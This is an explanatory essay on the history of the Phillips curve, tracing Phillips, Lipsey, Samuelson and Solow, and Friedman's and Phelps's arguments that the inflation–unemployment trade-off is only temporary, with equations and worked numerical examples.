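# Friedman and Phelps's prediction that the Phillips curve would break down

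## Inflation, unemployment and the Phillips curve before 1967

In 1967 and 1968 two American economists, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, argued that a government could not permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Unemployment might fall for a while, but workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices. Unemployment would then return to its earlier level, while inflation stayed high. Early statistical tests contradicted their argument, but in the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. The argument became economics' best-known case of a theory anticipating the data, and people now cite it in arguments about advanced AI.

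Friedman and Phelps criticised a way of using the Phillips curve, a relation in which lower unemployment goes with faster growth of wages or prices. Inflation is the rate at which the general level of prices rises, usually over a year. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) without a job. A money wage is the amount a worker is paid, and a real wage is what that amount will buy. The two can move in opposite directions. If a worker on £10.00 an hour gets a 3 per cent rise, to £10.30, in a year when prices go up by 5 per cent, goods that cost £10.00 a year ago now cost £10.50. The money wage has risen, but the real wage has fallen by about 2 per cent.

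Monetary policy is a central bank's management of interest rates and the money supply. Lower rates encourage borrowing and spending, and when spending rises, firms want more workers. Governments can also raise total spending, or aggregate demand, through fiscal policy, by cutting taxes or spending more themselves. Economists wanted to know how much the extra demand would raise employment and how much it would raise wages and prices.

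Before 1958, the usual view was that extra demand raised output, with little effect on prices, until the economy reached "full employment", after which it raised prices. Gordon, in *The History of the Phillips Curve*, describes how badly the American 1950s fitted this view. Inflation did not fall for even a single quarter in the recession of 1953–54, and it then rose from 1955 to 1957 although labour markets were slack.

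### Phillips's curve for Britain

A. W. Phillips, a New Zealander at the London School of Economics, replaced the corner with a smooth curve. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage*, treated the money wage as a price that, like any other, rises when demand exceeds supply. When unemployment is low, employers bid against each other for staff and wages rise fast. When it is high, wages fall only slowly, because workers resist taking less than the going rate. Phillips also expected employers to bid harder in a year when business was picking up than in a year with the same average unemployment when business was declining.

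The cost of living played only a small part in this scheme. Phillips gave an example in which productivity (output per worker) grows by 2 per cent a year, while competition for labour pushes wages up by 3 per cent and import prices also rise by 3 per cent. Retail prices then rise by about 1 per cent. Tying pay to the cost of living would not change wages, since employers are already giving raises larger than the rise in prices. With imports worth a fifth of national income, import prices would have to rise by more than about 13 per cent in a year before the cost of living began to push wages up. Workers' expectations about future prices played no part in the scheme.

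To fit the curve Phillips took British figures for 1861 to 1913, sorted the years into six groups by their unemployment rate, and averaged each group, so that years of rising and falling unemployment roughly cancelled out. The curve through those averages was

$$w = 9.638\,U^{-1.394} - 0.900$$

where $w$ is the yearly percentage change in money wages and $U$ is the unemployment rate in per cent. It bends very sharply. Unemployment of 8 per cent goes with wages falling by 0.4 per cent a year, and 4 per cent with wages rising by 0.5. At 2 per cent unemployment wages rise by 2.8 per cent, and at 1 per cent by 8.7. Halving unemployment from 8 to 4 per cent therefore costs less than one point of wage growth, while halving it from 2 to 1 costs about six.

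Phillips then compared this pre-1914 curve with data from later years, which he had not used to fit it. From 1925 to 1929 unemployment averaged 10.94 per cent and wages fell by 0.60 per cent a year, close to the 0.56 per cent fall implied by the curve. In 1955 wages rose by 6.9 per cent, against 6.8 on the curve, and in 1956 by 7.9 per cent, against 8.0.

That is an impressive result for a relation estimated on Victorian and Edwardian data, but the close fit partly reflects how Phillips treated the data. The post-war match depends on comparing each year's wage change with unemployment seven months earlier, a lag he introduced after seeing that the points without it formed a loop around the curve. He also had explanations for the years that didn't fit. Wages rose by 10.5 per cent in 1951, about twice the 5.2 per cent on the curve, and Phillips attributed this to import prices, which had jumped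 after the devaluation of sterling and the outbreak of the Korean War. In 1921 and 1922 wages fell by 22.2 and 19.1 per cent, far more than any fall on the curve, as the cost of living collapsed. These explanations are reasonable, and the import-price exception was part of the hypothesis from the start, but allowing several exceptions makes the relation easier to confirm.

At the end of the paper, Phillips used the curve to estimate the unemployment rates that would keep prices and money wages stable. If productivity grew by 2 per cent a year, wages could grow at the same rate without raising the labour cost of each unit of output, so prices could stay stable with unemployment a little under 2½ per cent. Stable money wages would require about 5½ per cent. Gordon writes that Phillips did not mention policy implications at all. That is a bit strong, because both estimates bear on where to hold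 aggregate demand. But Phillips did not recommend either rate, called the conclusions "of course tentative", and asked for much more detailed research into wages, prices and productivity. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, puts the 1958 curve in the weakest of five classes of estimate, a relation that fits its sample but is not claimed to hold if the process generating the data changes.

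The American economist Irving Fisher noticed a similar pattern before Phillips did. He found a correlation of up to 90 per cent between price changes and unemployment in US data for 1915 to 1925, according to Humphrey (1986) in *From Trade-offs to Policy Ineffectiveness*. Fisher thought that the price changes caused the changes in unemployment, while Phillips had the reverse in mind.

### Lipsey's explanation by excess demand

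Phillips had given the economic reasoning in a couple of paragraphs. In 1960 Richard Lipsey, a colleague at the London School of Economics, turned it into an explicit model. Wilton (1980) sets out the steps in *Wage Inflation in Canada, 1955-75*. The supply of labour matches the demand for it at only one wage. At any lower wage, firms want more labour than workers offer. This gap is excess demand, and firms competing for workers bid the wage up until the gap closes.

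Few economists would dispute this, but it gives only the direction in which wages move. A Phillips curve also requires wages to rise faster when excess demand is greater, and unemployment to be a dependable measure of excess demand, which nobody can observe directly. The second assumption helps to explain why the curve bends. Even in a boom, some people are between jobs, lack the right skills or live in the wrong place for the vacancies on offer, so unemployment never reaches zero. As excess demand grows, unemployment falls towards a minimum, and each further reduction requires a larger increase in excess demand, and hence a larger rise in wages.

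Lipsey's model also assumes that the money wage, rather than the real wage, responds to excess demand. Wilton calls this the most controversial part of the model, and Friedman would later attack it. In a textbook labour market, supply and demand depend on the real wage, because workers care what their pay will buy and firms care what labour costs relative to the price of what they sell. The difference hardly matters when prices are fairly steady, since a 3 per cent rise in money wages is then close to a 3 per cent rise in real wages, but it matters a good deal once prices are rising at 5 per cent.

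Lipsey's model also left room for a lasting trade-off, in which an economy could have lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lipsey assumed a single point of balance between supply and demand, but he allowed that the labour market might stay away from it in the long run, as Palumbo (2023) points out in *Richard Lipsey and the "Tyranny" of a Unique Labour Market Equilibrium*. Unemployment could then stay low while wages rose at the same fast rate every year, and nothing in the model would return the economy to balance.

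Lipsey used more conventional statistical methods than Phillips and rejected many of the 1958 paper's secondary hypotheses. But he confirmed its main finding that wage growth was related to the level of unemployment.

### Samuelson and Solow's price curve for the United States

Voters and central banks care more about prices than wage rates, and those in America had no particular reason to trust a British curve. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, both of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addressed both issues in a December 1959 talk to the American Economic Association that was mostly a survey of rival theories of inflation. The published version, *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy* (Samuelson and Solow, 1960), includes a scatter diagram of yearly wage growth in US manufacturing against unemployment. They admitted that at first sight the points were all over the place.

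They found a rough pattern when they looked at each period separately. The 1930s did not fit it, since wages rose or held steady despite mass unemployment. In the first decade of the twentieth century and in the 1920s, wages grew by 2 to 3 per cent a year when unemployment was about 3 per cent. After 1946, the same wage growth came with unemployment of 5 or 6 per cent. So the American relation, unlike the British one, had already shifted unfavourably once within living memory.

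The step from wages to prices was simple arithmetic, which Hoover (2014), in *The Genesis of Samuelson and Solow's Price-Inflation Phillips Curve*, reconstructs:

price inflation = growth of money wages − growth of productivity

If pay and output per hour both rise by 2½ per cent, the labour cost of each unit does not change and gives firms no reason to raise prices. If pay rises by 7 per cent instead, unit labour cost rises by about 4½ per cent and prices follow. Samuelson and Solow took 2½ per cent as the normal growth of American productivity and shifted the wage curve down by that amount.

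They marked two points on the resulting price curve, one with stable prices and about 5½ per cent unemployment, the other with 3 per cent unemployment and prices rising by about 4½ per cent a year. In the caption, they called the curve a "menu of choice" between degrees of unemployment and price stability. They expected competing political pressures to leave the country somewhere between the two points.

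Samuelson and Solow rightly called these figures "guesses", since they ran no regression and did not derive the price curve by plotting prices against unemployment. The first point on the curve follows from their reading of the post-war wage data. They did not explain the second, but Hoover calculates that it implies wage growth of 7 per cent, and finds that wages grew by 8 per cent on average in the four post-war years with unemployment near 3 per cent. The guess was therefore a fair one, though four years of data are little evidence for a national menu of choices between inflation and unemployment.

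They also warned that the menu described the next few years and that it would be wrong to expect it to keep its shape in the longer run, because policy itself might shift it. They gave two examples of what could happen if a government held demand down. Slack markets might lower wage expectations, so that after a decade the country could have stable prices with less unemployment than the curve implied. Or long spells out of work might leave more and more people cut off from the available jobs, and stable prices would then require more unemployment than before.

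Samuelson and Solow were less definite about the opposite case, a government that pushes demand up, which was the one that mattered most in the 1960s. Earlier in the paper they had suggested that a period of high demand and rising prices shapes attitudes and expectations in ways that favour further inflation. But they declined to conclude that inflation must therefore speed up, writing that creeping inflation might lead only to creeping inflation. Many economists have since described the paper as offering policymakers a stable relation to exploit. Forder (2010) rejects that description in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*.

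### The American record from 1960 to 1967

The curve held up well over the next few years. According to Gordon, President Kennedy's economic advisers, led by Walter Heller with Solow in a supporting role, thought the previous administration had accepted too much unemployment. They persuaded Kennedy to propose large income tax cuts, which took effect under President Johnson in 1964 and 1965. Spending on the Vietnam War then added to demand.

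| Year | Unemployment rate (%) | Rise in consumer prices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 1961 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| 1962 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 1963 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| 1964 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 1965 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 1966 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 1967 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

The unemployment figures are from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?*, and the inflation figures are changes in the yearly average of the consumer price index. From 1961 on, unemployment fell by almost three points and inflation rose by about two. Inflation rose slowly at first, then quickly once unemployment dropped below 5 per cent, which is roughly where the Phillips curve should steepen.

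Inflation also came out close to the 1960 guesses at low unemployment, the end of the range that interested the government. Drawing the whole curve requires a third point, and Hoover gets one from the wage data, with prices falling by 2½ per cent a year at 8 per cent unemployment. A curve of Phillips's form through all three points gives inflation of about 1.4 per cent when unemployment is 4.5 per cent, and about 2.7 per cent when it is 3.8 per cent. Actual inflation was 1.6 per cent in 1965, 2.9 per cent in 1966 and 3.1 per cent in 1967. The fit was poor at high unemployment. In 1961, when unemployment was 6.7 per cent, the curve implied that prices would fall by more than 1 per cent, but they rose.

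An economist looking at this table in 1967 had decent reason to think that the trade-off was real and that its rough terms were known. But inflation had stayed at or below 1.7 per cent until 1966, and Hoover writes in an encyclopedia entry on the curve that the inverse relation depends on steady inflation. Two years of inflation at around 3 per cent could not show whether the terms would stay the same once people had come to expect rising prices.

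## Friedman's argument that the trade-off is temporary

Friedman, a professor at the University of Chicago, made his case in Washington on 29 December 1967, in his presidential address to the American Economic Association. The address was about what a central bank can and cannot do, and the Phillips curve takes up little more than a page of it. He worried that economists, who had once dismissed monetary policy, now expected too much of it. In *The Role of Monetary Policy*, the text published in the *American Economic Review*, Friedman (1968) said that monetary policy could not hold either interest rates or unemployment at a chosen level for more than "very limited periods".

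He did not number the steps of his argument about unemployment, but it has five premises:

1. Workers and firms care about real wages, not money wages.
2. The structure of the labour market fixes a single unemployment rate, the natural rate, at which real wages grow at a pace they can keep up indefinitely. Monetary policy does not affect it.
3. Workers and firms agree money wages ahead of time, on the basis of the inflation they expect.
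4. When inflation is higher than they expected, unemployment falls for a while.
5. People eventually notice the inflation and come to expect it.

Unemployment therefore returns to the natural rate even if inflation stays high, so monetary policy cannot keep it away from that rate permanently. Economists call this the natural-rate hypothesis. The argument also leads to the accelerationist prediction, which says that to keep unemployment below the natural rate, a central bank must keep pushing inflation above the rate people expect, so inflation keeps rising.

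### Money wages and real wages

Friedman called Phillips's article important and original, but said its "basic defect" was failing to distinguish money wages from real wages. He thought Phillips had implicitly assumed that everyone expected stable prices and would keep expecting them whatever happened to actual prices.

Friedman's counter-example was Brazil, where a few years earlier people had expected prices to rise by more than 75 per cent a year. With inflation at 75 per cent, money wages have to rise by 75 per cent to keep real wages constant. Workers whose labour is in excess supply get a raise of, say, 65 per cent, which is a cut in real terms. On Phillips's British curve, wage growth of 65 per cent would imply an unemployment rate of about a quarter of 1 per cent.

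When the Brazilian government brought inflation down to about 45 per cent, unemployment rose sharply. Friedman attributed this to wages, which were still influenced by earlier expectations and went on rising faster than prices, making labour more expensive in real terms. He said that every attempt to push inflation below the expected rate had the same result, but he gave no figures. The historian of economics James Forder notes in *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address* that Brazil is the only example Friedman gave of the expectations effect. One country with extreme inflation is weak evidence for a claim about the United States, where prices were rising by 3 per cent.

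In a long footnote, Friedman made a prediction that is easier to test. If people build expected inflation into wages, then a Phillips curve for money wages should look stable in any country and period with steady inflation, and should lie higher where average inflation is higher. Where inflation varies a lot, the curve should be less distinct. Friedman thought this matched the experience of researchers, who had found that their estimates improved when they added the rate of price change. Forder points out that Friedman was therefore acknowledging that the statistical work after Phillips had largely stopped making Phillips's mistake.

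### The natural rate of unemployment

Friedman defined the natural rate of unemployment as the level "ground out by the Walrasian system of general equilibrium equations". Léon Walras, a nineteenth-century French economist, had described an economy as a set of equations for all its markets that together determine every relative price and quantity. In the simplest version, everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one. Friedman wanted the equations to include the actual features of labour and product markets, including market imperfections, random changes in supply and demand, the cost of finding out about vacancies and available workers, and the cost of moving. With these included, some people are always out of work.

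Unemployment is at its natural rate when real wages are rising at their normal long-run pace, which depends on factors such as technology and investment. Real wages rise faster when unemployment is lower and come under downward pressure when it is higher. When real wages are on their normal path, money wages grow by the normal amount plus expected inflation, and inflation has not surprised anyone. Economists therefore usually define the natural rate as the unemployment rate at which actual inflation equals expected inflation.

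Friedman took the word "natural" from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who wrote of a natural rate of interest. He used it only to separate real forces from monetary ones, and he said the natural rate of unemployment could change. He thought minimum wages, strong unions and federal laws on contractors' pay raised it in the United States, while better employment exchanges and more information about vacancies would lower it. So in his view a government can reduce unemployment permanently, but only by changing how the labour market works.

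Friedman asserted that there is only one such rate but did not prove it. Lipsey's model, by contrast, had allowed the labour market to stay out of balance indefinitely.

### From faster money growth to accelerating inflation

Friedman then supposed that a central bank aims at 3 per cent unemployment when the natural rate is higher, prices have been stable, and people expect them to stay stable. The example was hypothetical, since the official American target was 4 per cent. Friedman had used 4 per cent in a July 1967 draft, which Forder found among Friedman's papers.

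When the central bank speeds up the growth of money, people hold more cash than they want, interest rates fall at first, and spending rises. Because firms and workers have already set prices and wages in advance, the extra spending initially raises mostly output and employment.

Prices then begin to rise, and they rise faster than wages. Suppose prices go up by 3 per cent and money wages by 2 per cent. Labour has become about 1 per cent cheaper relative to the price of what a firm sells, so the firm wants more of it. Workers who still expect stable prices think their pay will buy 2 per cent more, so more of them accept jobs or work longer hours. Both respond this way to the same money wage because firms judge it by the prices they now receive, while workers judge it by the prices they expect. As employment rises, unemployment falls to 3 per cent.

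But the workers have taken a 1 per cent cut in real pay, and they find this out when they go shopping. They start to expect prices to rise and ask for larger raises, which firms that are short of labour grant. As real wages recover, firms no longer have a reason to employ the extra workers, and unemployment goes back up even though money is still growing at the new, faster rate. To get unemployment down to 3 per cent again, the central bank has to speed up money growth again.

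Suppose inflation has to be two points above the expected rate to hold unemployment at 3 per cent, and people expect whatever inflation they saw last year. Starting from zero, inflation then has to be 2 per cent in the first year, 4 in the second, 6 in the third and 8 in the fourth. If the central bank then keeps inflation at 8 per cent, people come to expect 8 per cent, and unemployment returns to the natural rate. As Friedman put it, "A rising rate of inflation may reduce unemployment, a high rate will not." He thought that people who believed in a permanent trade-off had confused high inflation with rising inflation.

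By the same argument, a central bank that aims for unemployment above the natural rate will make prices fall faster and faster. Friedman also argued against aiming at the natural rate itself, because nobody knows what it is and unemployment moves around it for many reasons unrelated to money. If a central bank responded to each movement, money growth would drift at random.

### Interest rates and the time scale

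Friedman had already made the same argument about interest rates, and many in his audience agreed with him on that. A central bank that wants lower rates buys bonds. This raises bond prices and increases the quantity of money, so interest rates fall at first. But spending then increases, which raises incomes and the demand for loans, while rising prices reduce what the new money will buy. Within a year or two, rates return to where they would have been without the purchases. If people then come to expect inflation, rates go higher still. A lender who wants a real return of 3 per cent will charge about 8 per cent when expecting inflation of 5 per cent, and borrowers will pay it because they expect to repay in money that is worth less. To keep rates down, the central bank has to buy bonds on an ever larger scale.

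Friedman had better evidence for this claim about interest rates than for his claim about unemployment. After the Second World War, central banks in one country after another tried to keep interest rates low and gave up, including the Federal Reserve in the early 1950s. Friedman also pointed out that interest rates were high where money had grown fast, as in Brazil and Chile, and low where it had grown slowly, as in Switzerland. The parallel makes his argument about unemployment more plausible, since people who allow for inflation when they lend money will probably also allow for it when they agree a wage. It does not show how fully or how soon they will do so.

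Friedman admitted that he had no systematic evidence on how long unemployment would take to adjust and could offer only "a personal judgment". He thought the first effects of unexpectedly higher inflation would last two to five years and then begin to reverse. Full adjustment would take "a couple of decades", about as long as for interest rates. Adjustment would be much faster after changes in inflation as large as those in South America.

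Later writers often shorten Friedman's timescale. Mankiw and Reis (2018), in *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought*, say the real effects dissipate in two to five years, but in the published address they only begin to reverse after that time. By Friedman's figures, unemployment could stay somewhat below the natural rate for ten years or more after a single rise in inflation, so a few years of low unemployment would not have been evidence against his argument. According to Forder, Friedman also wrote in the July draft that the explosion of inflation in the United States might take "quinquennia, not years or months".

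### Forder's objection to the wage passage

Forder (2016) identifies a flaw in the step where unemployment falls, in *A Neglected Inconsistency in Milton Friedman's AEA Presidential Address*. Friedman wrote that the unemployed respond to the first rise in demand by taking jobs at "former nominal wages", meaning unchanged money wages. A few lines later he wrote that the real wages employees anticipated had gone up. Both can be true only if workers expect prices to fall. If the 2 per cent raise in the example above becomes zero, firms still want more workers, because labour is now about 3 per cent cheaper to them. But workers see the same offer as before, so they have no new reason to accept it.

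Laidler (1995), in *Some Aspects of Monetarism Circa 1970*, had noticed the problem earlier and thought that Friedman was mixing two mechanisms. In one, prices are slow to move, so higher demand first raises output and employment, and excess demand for labour then pushes wages up. In the other, prices change first, people misread the change in real wages, and employment rises as a result. In this second case employment cannot rise before the price changes that cause it, yet Friedman had also said that output and employment move first, a contradiction that changing a word would not remove. In 1994 Friedman wrote to Laidler that there was still no satisfactory way to predict how a change in total spending would divide between prices and output.

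Forder initially suggested that "former" might be a typing error for "higher" or "firmer", but his later work in the archive makes that unlikely. Forder (2017) reports in *An Inconsistency in Friedman's Presidential Address to the AEA* that the July draft also has people taking jobs at "former wages". There, the phrase fits the next step, in which strong demand leads firms to raise their prices and then to bid up wages. Friedman introduced the contradiction when he revised the draft, apparently by attaching the story about misjudged real wages to an opening he had written for a different story.

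Friedman later gave a consistent account in his Nobel lecture, *Inflation and Unemployment* (1976), in which money wages rise at the start. Each producer sees stronger demand for its own product and cannot tell whether other prices are rising too, so it offers higher money wages to attract workers. Workers buy many different goods and are slow to learn that prices in general have risen, so they mistake the raise for a real one. Friedman also gives a role to long-term commitments between firms and workers, because people who have agreed terms on the basis of one inflation rate cannot adjust immediately when the rate changes.

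The faulty passage concerns only why unexpected inflation lowers unemployment in the first place, so the conclusion that the trade-off is temporary does not depend on it. The effect wears off because people come to expect inflation correctly and build it into wages and prices. Real wages are then what they would have been with stable prices, and nobody has a reason to hire or work more than before. As Friedman said in his Nobel lecture, "Only surprises matter." Misread wages, slow-adjusting prices or long contracts could each explain the short-run effect, provided that they work through unexpected inflation. Forder agrees that the argument is easy to repair.

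Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, go further and call the Phillips curve itself incidental to Friedman's main message. They take that message to be that in the longer run monetary policy controls only the price level, and they think it has held up better than the curve has. (Their working paper has unemployment rising after an unexpected monetary expansion, which is a slip. It falls.)

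The usual view before 1958 was that an economy short of full employment could add jobs without raising wages or prices. If so, people would have no inflation to learn to expect, and nothing in Friedman's argument would push unemployment back up. Forder argues that this was still the standard view in the 1960s, and that Friedman's real disagreement with it was over whether the economy has a single point of balance. James Tobin, a leading Keynesian economist of the period, later recalled having thought that Friedman accepted a Keynesian explanation of unemployment above the natural rate.

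Friedman could reply that unemployment in such an economy is above its natural rate, and that his argument concerns attempts to push it below that rate. That is a fair reply, but his argument then depends mostly on the second premise. If stable prices are compatible with 4, 5 or 6 per cent unemployment, a central bank may have considerable room to lower unemployment before inflation starts to rise.

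### What Friedman left informal

Friedman also had no explicit theory of how people form expectations. In the address he says only that employees "start to reckon on rising prices". Because he expected the effects of a surprise to last so long, Mankiw and Reis think it most natural to read him as assuming adaptive expectations, in which people revise their forecast by some fraction of their last error. The accelerationist prediction depends heavily on the choice of theory. The table shows the inflation needed to hold unemployment at 3 per cent in the earlier example, where inflation has to be two points above the expected rate.

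| What people expect | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable prices, whatever happens | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Their last forecast, corrected by half of its error | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Last year's inflation | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Last year's inflation plus last year's increase in it | 2% | 6% | 12% | 20% |

The first row shows a permanent trade-off. Friedman found this absurd when inflation was as high as Brazil's. But when inflation is 1 or 2 per cent a year, many people might not bother to adjust to it, and he gave no argument that they would.

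The last row is close to what Friedman had in mind in the July draft, where he wrote that the public would sooner or later anticipate "higher derivatives" of prices, meaning the change in inflation as well as inflation itself. He left this out of the final address, but it casts doubt on his claim that accelerating inflation can hold unemployment down. If people can learn to expect a steady acceleration, it will stop lowering unemployment too. Hall and Sargent note that keeping unemployment low for good through ever-higher inflation would contradict the idea that monetary policy has no lasting real effects.

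Friedman did not say how large the natural rate was. He wrote that economists had no method of estimating it "accurately and readily", and that it would change from time to time. American unemployment was 3.8 per cent in 1967, and listeners could not have worked out from his address whether that was too low to last. The best clue would have been inflation, since rising inflation suggests that unemployment is below the natural rate. But this makes the theory hard to refute with any one episode, because whatever inflation does, one can infer a natural rate that is consistent with it.

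Comparisons over longer periods are a better test. Friedman would be wrong if high but steady inflation lastingly lowered unemployment across countries or decades. Predicting how fast inflation would rise in a particular case requires an equation for how expected inflation changes, and Phelps, working separately, had already written one.

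## Phelps's model of expected inflation and unemployment

Phelps, who had been working on the theory of economic growth, wrote his first article on the Phillips curve in the spring of 1966, while on a research grant at the London School of Economics. *Economica*, which had carried Phillips's article, published Phelps's in August 1967, four months before Friedman's address. In *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment Over Time*, Phelps (1967) added expected inflation to the curve, wrote down a rule for how that expectation changes, and asked which path of unemployment a government should choose. He won the 2006 Nobel prize in economics for the work in this article and another from 1968, according to the Financial Times' *Edmund Phelps, Nobel-winning economist, 1933-2026* (2026).

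### The equation and the expectations rule

Phelps's curve concerns price inflation rather than wage growth, and it uses "utilisation" in place of unemployment. Utilisation in his model amounts to the share of the population in work, so high utilisation means low unemployment. In present-day notation his equation is

$$\pi = \pi^e + f(y)$$

where $\pi$ is actual inflation, $\pi^e$ is expected inflation, $y$ is utilisation, and $f(y)$ is the inflation that demand adds to what people already expect. (Phelps worked with expected deflation instead, and apologised to the reader for it.) At one level of utilisation, $y^*$, the function $f$ is zero. Above that level it is positive, and it rises more and more steeply, so the curve bends the way Phillips's did. Below $y^*$ it is negative.

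The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Edmund Phelps's Contributions to Macroeconomics* (2006) restates the equation in terms of the unemployment rate, $u$. With $g$ for the new function, it reads

$$\pi = \pi^e + g(u)$$

Here $g$ falls as unemployment rises and is zero at $u^*$. Phelps called $u^*$ the equilibrium unemployment rate, and Friedman called it the natural rate. Economists call the equation the expectations-augmented Phillips curve.

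The equation multiplies expected inflation by exactly one. If people expect one more percentage point of inflation, actual inflation is one point higher at every level of unemployment, so the whole curve moves up by one point. Phelps thought there could be "no real question" about this. If the coefficient were less than one, an economy with steady inflation of 7 per cent would have permanently higher employment than one with steady inflation of 2 per cent, even though people in both foresaw inflation correctly. This argument from principle depends on the assumption that people allow for every point of inflation they foresee.

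The second equation describes how expectations change. Phelps took it from Phillip Cagan, who had used it in a 1956 study of hyperinflation. In its simplest form it is

$$\frac{d\pi^e}{dt} = \lambda(\pi - \pi^e)$$

The left-hand side is how fast expected inflation is changing. The bracket is the current forecasting error, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that measures how quickly people correct it. This equation formalizes adaptive expectations. Phelps allowed the response to be nonlinear, but required it to be zero when the error is zero.

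### Why the long-run curve is vertical

The first equation can be rearranged to show that the forecasting error, $\pi - \pi^e$, equals $g(u)$. Putting this into the second gives

$$\frac{d\pi^e}{dt} = \lambda\,g(u)$$

So the change in expected inflation depends only on unemployment. If a government holds unemployment below $u^*$, then $g(u)$ is positive and expected inflation rises without limit. Actual inflation stays a fixed distance above expected inflation, so it also rises without limit, which is the accelerationist prediction. If the government holds unemployment above $u^*$, both fall.

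Inflation can be steady only if expected inflation is constant, which requires $g(u) = 0$. Because $g$ always falls as unemployment rises, it is zero at only one unemployment rate, $u^*$. At $u^*$, inflation can stay at any rate, such as 2 per cent, 10 per cent or minus 1 per cent, provided that people expect it. The long-run curve is therefore a vertical line at $u^*$ on a diagram with unemployment on the horizontal axis and inflation on the vertical axis.

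All of this depends on the coefficient of one. Suppose the coefficient is $b$, so that $\pi = b\pi^e + g(u)$. In a steady state actual and expected inflation are equal, and the equation becomes

$$\pi = \frac{g(u)}{1-b}$$

If lowering unemployment by one point raises inflation by half a point in the short run, then in the long run it raises inflation by one point when $b$ is 0.5, two and a half when $b$ is 0.8, and five when $b$ is 0.9. A permanent trade-off exists in each case, but it worsens as $b$ rises and disappears only when $b$ reaches one. Phelps conceded in a footnote that the coefficient might be less than one, but noted that the long-run curve would still be steeper than the short-run one. A government would still have to consider the later effects of its policy, but they would matter less.

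Phelps knew that statistical studies had found fairly stable Phillips curves. He suggested that they had averaged several curves, each for a different rate of expected inflation, and that these rates had varied only within a small range. Some studies had found that actual inflation had a weak effect on wage growth, which he attributed to actual inflation being a very poor proxy for expected inflation. Both explanations are plausible, but they could also be used to dismiss nearly any estimate that contradicts the coefficient of one. Phelps did not estimate the coefficient, $u^*$ or $\lambda$.

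### Eight years at 4 per cent unemployment

An example with invented numbers shows how the model behaves. The natural rate is 5 per cent, and each point of unemployment below it adds half a point to inflation. People expect whatever inflation was last year, which in yearly steps means that $\lambda$ is one. Inflation in year $t$ is then

$$\pi_t = \pi_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}(5 - u_t)$$

Inflation starts at 2 per cent. The government holds unemployment at 4 per cent for eight years, then holds it at 6 per cent until inflation returns to 2 per cent.

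| Year | Unemployment | Expected inflation | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 4% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 4% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 9 | 6% | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| 12 | 6% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| 16 | 6% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 17 | 5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In the first year the policy looks attractive, since unemployment falls by a full point and inflation rises by only half a point. By the eighth year unemployment is no lower than it was in the first, and inflation is 6 per cent. Going back to 5 per cent unemployment at that point would stop inflation from rising but would not bring it down, because people now expect 6 per cent.

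Bringing inflation down by four points takes eight years at 6 per cent unemployment. A government could do it faster with 7 per cent for four years or 9 per cent for two. Each option adds eight point-years of unemployment, where a point-year is one extra point of unemployment for one year. The boom had reduced unemployment by the same amount, so unemployment averages exactly 5 per cent over the whole episode. The government has only moved unemployment from the first eight years to the later ones, with higher inflation in between.

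Slower learning changes less than one might expect, because it slows both the rise in expected inflation and its later fall. If people correct only half of each error, inflation reaches 4.25 per cent instead of 6 per cent after eight years, but expected inflation returns to 2 per cent only after another eight years at 6 per cent unemployment.

The straight-line example understates the unemployment needed to reverse the boom's inflation, because Phelps's curve bends. Unemployment one point above the natural rate lowers inflation by less than unemployment one point below it raises inflation. If the extra point lowers inflation by only 0.4 of a point a year instead of 0.5, returning to the old inflation rate takes ten years at 6 per cent unemployment. In Phelps's version, a boom followed by a full return to the old inflation rate leaves average unemployment above the natural rate.

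### The government's choice over time

Economists usually chose between inflation and unemployment by drawing the Phillips curve for zero expected inflation and picking the best point on it. Phelps cited recent work by Lipsey and the American economist Arthur Okun as examples. Most economists thought that reducing unemployment somewhat below $u^*$ was worth the little inflation it caused. But once people expect that inflation, the curve moves up and the government faces a worse set of choices. If it insists on the same unemployment rate, inflation explodes. Phelps thought it more likely that the government would accept somewhat more unemployment and somewhat more inflation each time, until unemployment was back at $u^*$. Inflation would then be much higher than the government had planned, with no gain in employment.

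Phelps proposed choosing a whole path instead. He supposed that society gets some amount of well-being, $U$, at each moment, and that the government wants the largest total over all future time:

$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-\delta t}\,U\,dt$$

The number $\delta$ is the discount rate. If it is zero, well-being in thirty years counts as much as well-being today, and the higher it is, the less future well-being counts.

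Well-being in the model depends on consumption and leisure. Fully expected inflation reduces it only by making people waste time on extra trips to the bank. Lenders add expected inflation to the interest they charge, so people give up more interest by holding cash and go to the bank more often to hold less of it. Phelps left out the losses of pensioners and others on fixed incomes, reasoning that a government has better ways of helping them than raising unemployment. He also left out the nuisance of changing price lists. The case against inflation is therefore rather mild until inflation becomes so high that people give up money for barter.

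Phelps also had to explain why unemployment below $u^*$ would be desirable. In a perfect labour market it would not be, because people would be working more than they wanted to after misjudging inflation. But real labour markets have too few workers in some trades and regions and too many in others. Even at $u^*$, some people cannot find work they would willingly take, and a boom gives jobs to some of them. Phelps therefore saw the equilibrium rate as a constraint on policy rather than a desirable target. If a government could lower unemployment without raising inflation, the best rate would be below $u^*$.

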